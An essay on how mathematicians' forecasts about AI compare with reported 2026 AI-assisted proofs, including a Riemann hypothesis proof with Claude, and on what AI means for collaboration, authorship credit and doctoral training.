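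Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude used ideas from the simplified setting to try replacing the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X links for the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

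Using theta lifts in this way is close to the last task on Granville's list, bringing in a method from another part of mathematics. It also requires one of the human skills that Granville thought hard to program, adapting a known technique to a new situation. Alpöge says that he and Claude reached the idea of the chain together, but he has also said that he has little mastery of the area these functions come from.

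The proof went beyond Claude's training data in the sense that nobody had proved the hypothesis before, but many of its ingredients were familiar. As Torres notes, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. So Granville may have been partly right about how language models work but wrong about how much they could achieve that way.

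The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede deny that this is a proof, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Granville has a lot of sympathy with that idea, but it doesn't make his forecast right. He doubted that machines could go beyond people in proving things, and this one established a result that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

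### How the forecasts compare

Kevin Buzzard's expectations in 2021 were much like Granville's. He hoped that computers would soon fill in proofs of lemmas and offer powerful search tools, and they now do both. But he did not expect a machine to prove an interesting open problem unaided within ten years, and the October results refuted that forecast after about five. The Navier–Stokes result may also refute it, depending on how much OpenAI's model relied on people. The Riemann proof does not, because Alpöge guided it.

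Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who had worked at Google, was much bolder. The New York Times reported in *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (2023) that in 2019 he predicted that a computer system would match or exceed the best mathematicians at solving problems within a decade. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026. He was by far the closest of the four. AI solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, which had both defeated the best mathematicians, though it still needed one of them to steer the second result. Szegedy's date, which seemed extravagant when he chose it, now looks about right, although two famous solutions don't prove that AI is as good as the best people on every kind of problem.

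In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write papers as good as the year's best by 2030. The AI had to work on its own and cost about as much as human experts. Litt offered odds of three to one and conceded in 2026. The Riemann proof would not have settled the bet, because a mathematician helped the AI. Litt had already told Quanta Magazine that if a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof to him, he would happily learn it. No model has explained the proof to him so far.

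Granville is harder to score because he never gave a date by which machines would solve open problems. His list of tasks has held up well, and the one date he did give was too cautious. Both results count heavily against his doubts about machines finding proofs, though people deserve a large share of the credit for each. He had withdrawn much of that scepticism 17 months before the first result, at about the time Litt was offering three-to-one odds against the machines.

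Almost everyone else expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis later than it came. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as late as July, and 2035 just before the announcement. Claude itself put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Within a week of the proof, traders on a prediction market had raised the odds of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz thinks is an overreaction.

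## How would mathematicians work together and train students?

In April 2025, Granville told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians doing AI-assisted research would be "more like physicists". They would tend to state a guess first and hope it was right, and they would often be wrong. He didn't say whether he would welcome this. He was clearer about what mathematicians might lose if they stopped working through the details of proofs, which also matters for training students.

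### Guessing first

Granville told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that mathematical research is already an experimental process full of wrong guesses, and gave Bernhard Riemann as an example. For 70 years after Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, people admired it as a feat of pure thought. Then Carl Siegel found Riemann's scratch notes in the Göttingen archives, which included pages of calculations.

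Mathematicians publish conjectures, as Riemann did, but they build careers on theorems and usually keep their failed guesses to themselves. A theoretical physicist can publish an idea and leave others to test it. So the change Granville forecast is mainly that mathematicians would share ideas earlier and expect to be wrong more often.

AI has reduced the time mathematicians lose to wrong guesses. In the conversation that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, Terence Tao said he could now try "crazier things". He used to spend hours finding out that an idea failed immediately, and now he can ask AI to test it. This fits Granville's forecast, although Tao was describing how he explores ideas, not what he announces.

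### Dividing up the work

At present a mathematician usually does the whole job, from finding the idea to proving the lemmas, writing the paper and explaining it to others. The Quanta Magazine article of April 2025 suggests that AI will split this into separate jobs. The list is the magazine's, and Granville did not endorse it:

- developing theories to test
- translating conjectures into code that AI systems and proof assistants can use
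- checking that the machine is proving what people meant
- coordinating the collaborators
- explaining automated proofs to everyone else

Some people would also keep working by hand wherever AI had gaps. Johan Commelin, a mathematician at Utrecht University who also works on Lean, compared this to physics and chemistry, where theorists and experimenters value each other's work. Mark Kisin of Harvard drew a comparison with English departments, which mostly employ critics rather than novelists. He thought mathematicians might become critics of AI proofs within 10 to 100 years. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, which appeared 19 months after the article, is already an example of such work.

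Mathematicians had worked in large groups before. During the twentieth century, more than 100 contributed to a proof of over 10,000 pages that classified the finite simple groups, which are important objects in algebra. In 2014 Tao predicted that projects might one day involve hundreds of people at once, with computers checking the results. His fellow panellists were incredulous, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026).

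### The equational theories project

Tao tried out this way of working in September 2024, when he launched a project about magmas. A magma is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements to get an element of the set, such as the whole numbers with addition. A law is an equation that holds for all elements of the set, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the rule.

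One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. For example, the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z implies the commutative law:

1. Take any elements a and b.
2. Putting y = a and z = b in the law gives x ◇ x = a ◇ b.
3. Putting y = b and z = a gives x ◇ x = b ◇ a.
4. So a ◇ b = b ◇ a.

Mathematicians can refute an implication by finding one magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Suppose ◇ takes the average of two numbers. The order makes no difference, so the commutative law holds. But (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 0 ◇ 4 = 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 0 ◇ 2 = 1. So the commutative law does not imply the associative law, which says that the brackets make no difference.

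The project covered all 4,694 laws that use the rule at most four times. Asking whether each one implies each of the others gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had answered them all by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true. Shortcuts spared people most of the work. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Lean checked a core of about 600,000 answers, and other programs derived the rest from those.

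More than 50 people, many of them amateurs, took part in the project. They claimed tasks on an online board, which allowed only one person per task at a time, and submitted their proofs in Lean. Co-authors normally know each other well enough to trust each other's work, but many of these participants were strangers and many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, so the project depended on machine checking.

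Language models did surprisingly little. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules, were much more effective, though some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, but otherwise language models mostly helped with code, including the code for the project's visual tools. On most of the hard questions, they suggested nothing that people could not already propose.

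People chose the methods, invented unusual magmas, tuned the provers and turned some of the computer output into readable proofs. About two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to find and formalize, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. Today's models could probably do much more of this work, so the project is better evidence about how to organize people than about what AI can contribute.

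One experiment resembled Granville's guess-first mathematics. Participants trained a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict whether one law implies another. After training on 1% of the answers, it was right about 99.3% of the time on new pairs, compared with about 63% for always answering "no". At that rate, it would still get roughly 150,000 of the 22 million pairs wrong. The data also left out 362 of the hardest questions, which nobody had yet answered. Mathematicians could use guesses like these to decide where to look, but they would still need proofs.

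### Tao's optimism and Granville's reserve

Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI could first explore millions of problems to give a rough overview, and people could then decide where to concentrate. He expected more projects in which no single person knows everything, and pointed out that the rest of the modern world works this way. Granville has not opposed such projects. His reservation is that his own understanding doesn't come from the bigger picture.

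The project gives each of them some support. It answered questions that nobody could have tackled without computers, and people with no graduate training could take part. But Bolan and colleagues credit its success partly to conditions that much of mathematics lacks. Each person could work on a small piece without understanding the others, the problems required little background, and everyone could see how many were left to solve.

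They also suspect that using automated provers so early made them miss more interesting human proofs. For one law, participants developed a sophisticated theory before finite counterexamples made it unnecessary. They say they would not have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first. This is good evidence for Granville's view that people learn from the struggle, even when they only want the answer.

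Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* objects to Tao's term "project manager" for the person who coordinates such work, and suggests alternatives such as "orchestra conductor" and "team leader". The term fits the equational theories project well because the project's task board followed a method used in software and industrial production.

By September 2026 Tao was worried about a different threat to collaboration. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warned that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Researchers might therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which would be a serious problem for projects like Tao's that invite strangers to join.

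Something similar had already happened to a group of volunteers. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began a project with Maryna Viazovska to formalize Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack balls in eight dimensions. The project became the basis of Hariharan's master's thesis. The team later opened the project to the public and accepted AI-written contributions. The company Math Inc. contributed in November 2025, then stopped communicating and finished the formal proof with its own AI system, Gauss.

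Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the formalization on its own was "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use. Its leaders feared that nobody would have a reason to improve the code once Math Inc. declared the job done. The company has since worked with them to give the team proper credit and promised to help revise the code. Avigad, who is now Hariharan's colleague at Carnegie Mellon, thinks it is too early to say how this will turn out.

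### Who is the author?

The equational theories paper lists 34 authors, and a companion document describes what each did. This is a sensible way to credit many people, but it doesn't settle how to assign credit when a machine finds the main idea.

The Leiden Declaration reserves credit and responsibility for humans. According to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, it grew out of a week-long meeting of 60 people from ten countries, 16 of whom began the drafting. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers has questioned the declaration's rule. Quanta Magazine reports that he noted OpenAI's model used difficult human mathematics to settle the unit distance conjecture, but thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

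AI companies differ in how they credit authors. OpenAI has signed papers with the company's name, and a spokesperson said one of them named no individuals because everyone there had contributed. Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Google DeepMind still names its researchers alongside their academic co-authors. Elsewhere, authors now often disclose that they used AI, but readers can't necessarily tell from this how much of the thinking the authors did themselves.

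This matters most to people who need a job. Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that a publication used to announce a result, identify who had contributed and show that they understood it. Now it may only announce the result. The journal editors Baker (2026) knows seem to be agreeing to judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced, according to *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*. Baker supports this, but asks how hiring committees will then assess candidates, since they have long treated papers in prestigious journals as evidence of ability.

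### What students learn from proofs

Granville told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that "95% of what we do is proof" and that much of mathematicians' understanding comes from struggling with proofs. If machines took proofs away, he said, "I'm not sure who we become". In 2025 he said that his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty", and that abstraction works best when used by people who also understand the practical side.

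These remarks were about mathematicians in general, not students, and Granville has no known forecast of how doctoral training will change. His June 2025 lecture has teaching in its title, but its abstract mentions only what mathematicians do, how they see their role and what they value. His video for Quanta, *When Computers Write Proofs, What's the Point of Mathematicians?*, is about Lean and what it means for the profession.

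What his remarks imply for doctoral students must therefore be inferred. Supervisors traditionally start students on tractable problems to develop their research skills. AI systems are becoming able to solve such problems, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026. By October, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model could produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. If Granville is right about where understanding comes from, a student who has AI solve the problem misses most of what they would have learned by working on it.

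Doctoral students could still learn by working by hand on problems that a model can solve, just as undergraduates learn from exercises that thousands of people have solved before them. But a first research problem also offers the chance to discover something new and publish it. Some students may not want to spend a year on a problem that a model can solve in an afternoon, and their supervisors may find it hard to tell them they should.

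Avigad takes little comfort in the often-made point that chess players still make a living even though machines play better. He notes that schools don't make children play chess for 13 years and that few people can live off teaching it.

Manuel Rivera, a mathematician at Purdue University, requires his doctoral students to disclose whether and how they use AI. Rivera (2026) argues in *Statement on AI usage for PhD students* that students build the maturity to judge AI's output by enduring confusion and following dead ends. Josephine Yu, a colleague whom Baker quotes, says that students need "time and space to struggle" and that AI is "burning the ladders for the next generation".

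### Would automation free people for ideas?

Heather Macbeth of Imperial College London has compared ordinary proofs with Lean proofs of the same theorems. She told Quanta Magazine that even research in pure mathematics contains a lot of computation. Lean users can do much of it with tactics, which are small programs that carry out routine steps, and so spend more effort explaining the main ideas. Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta expected mathematicians to respond to AI by working at a higher level of abstraction.

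History offers some support. In 1637 René Descartes showed how to turn geometric curves into equations, so that people could solve problems by algebra without picturing the curves. Isaac Newton found such methods tedious enough "to produce nausea" and believed that people who relied on them could not really understand what they were doing. He had a point that people would stop seeing the geometry, but he underestimated what they would gain from algebra, without which calculus would have been unimaginable.

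This precedent doesn't fully answer Granville, because people who used algebra still had to do the algebra, which was a new kind of hands-on work. A student who asks a model for a finished proof may do no mathematics at all. Daniel Litt imagined understanding a new result as a whole without knowing all its details, and admitted that he would have to learn to accept the feeling.

Two mathematicians who won Fields Medals in July 2026 disagree about how much mathematical work AI will leave for people. Yu Deng told reporters that people would supply the theories and AI the technical details, and that mathematicians would keep redefining what counts as a detail. Jacob Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians do now. He doubted that theory-building would be an exception, because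 similar claims about research mathematics had proved wrong.

For now, people who direct AI well seem to need research skills. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for an AI system that searches the literature, fills gaps in proofs and reviews drafts. He decides what the project is about and which methods to use before asking it to prove anything. Levent Alpöge's expertise also seems to have been necessary for the Riemann proof, as Quanta Magazine notes. Alpöge and Neckrasov both began learning mathematics before AI could do research, so their success doesn't show that someone could learn to direct a model without first proving things unaided.

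### Advice to students, and the missing evidence

Avigad urges mathematicians to take charge of AI and teach students to use it wisely while making sure they still acquire the core intuitions, but he does not say how to do both. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects human expertise to remain essential for choosing questions, providing key ideas and judging whether AI's results are reliable, according to the summary quoted by Tao (2026). It lists education and research assessment among its priorities. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers insists that only mathematicians should judge whether a result is interesting.

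Twenty-four mathematicians, including Kisin and Litt, met at Harvard in September 2026 to draw up recommendations for doctoral programmes, which they offered as a starting point for each department to discuss (Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). More concretely, Etingof and Gerovitch propose that departments rely less on papers and more on talks, discussions, oral examinations and collaborative work when they train students and hire staff. An examiner can ask students why a step works, which tests the understanding Granville cares about even if a machine found the proof. But oral examinations take a lot of experts' time and favour people who think quickly in front of others.

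None of this advice rests on evidence about which kind of training works. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs from almost 60 institutions about their careers, their use of AI and its effect on their research, but such a survey can't measure how well they have learned to do research. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), one doctoral student explained that they were leaving academia because the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for", not because of job security or because AI was better at mathematics.

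No known study compares doctoral students who use AI freely with students who first learn to prove things without it. Models became capable of mathematical research only in 2026, and a doctorate takes several years, so the first students to use them throughout their doctorates will probably not finish until about 2030.
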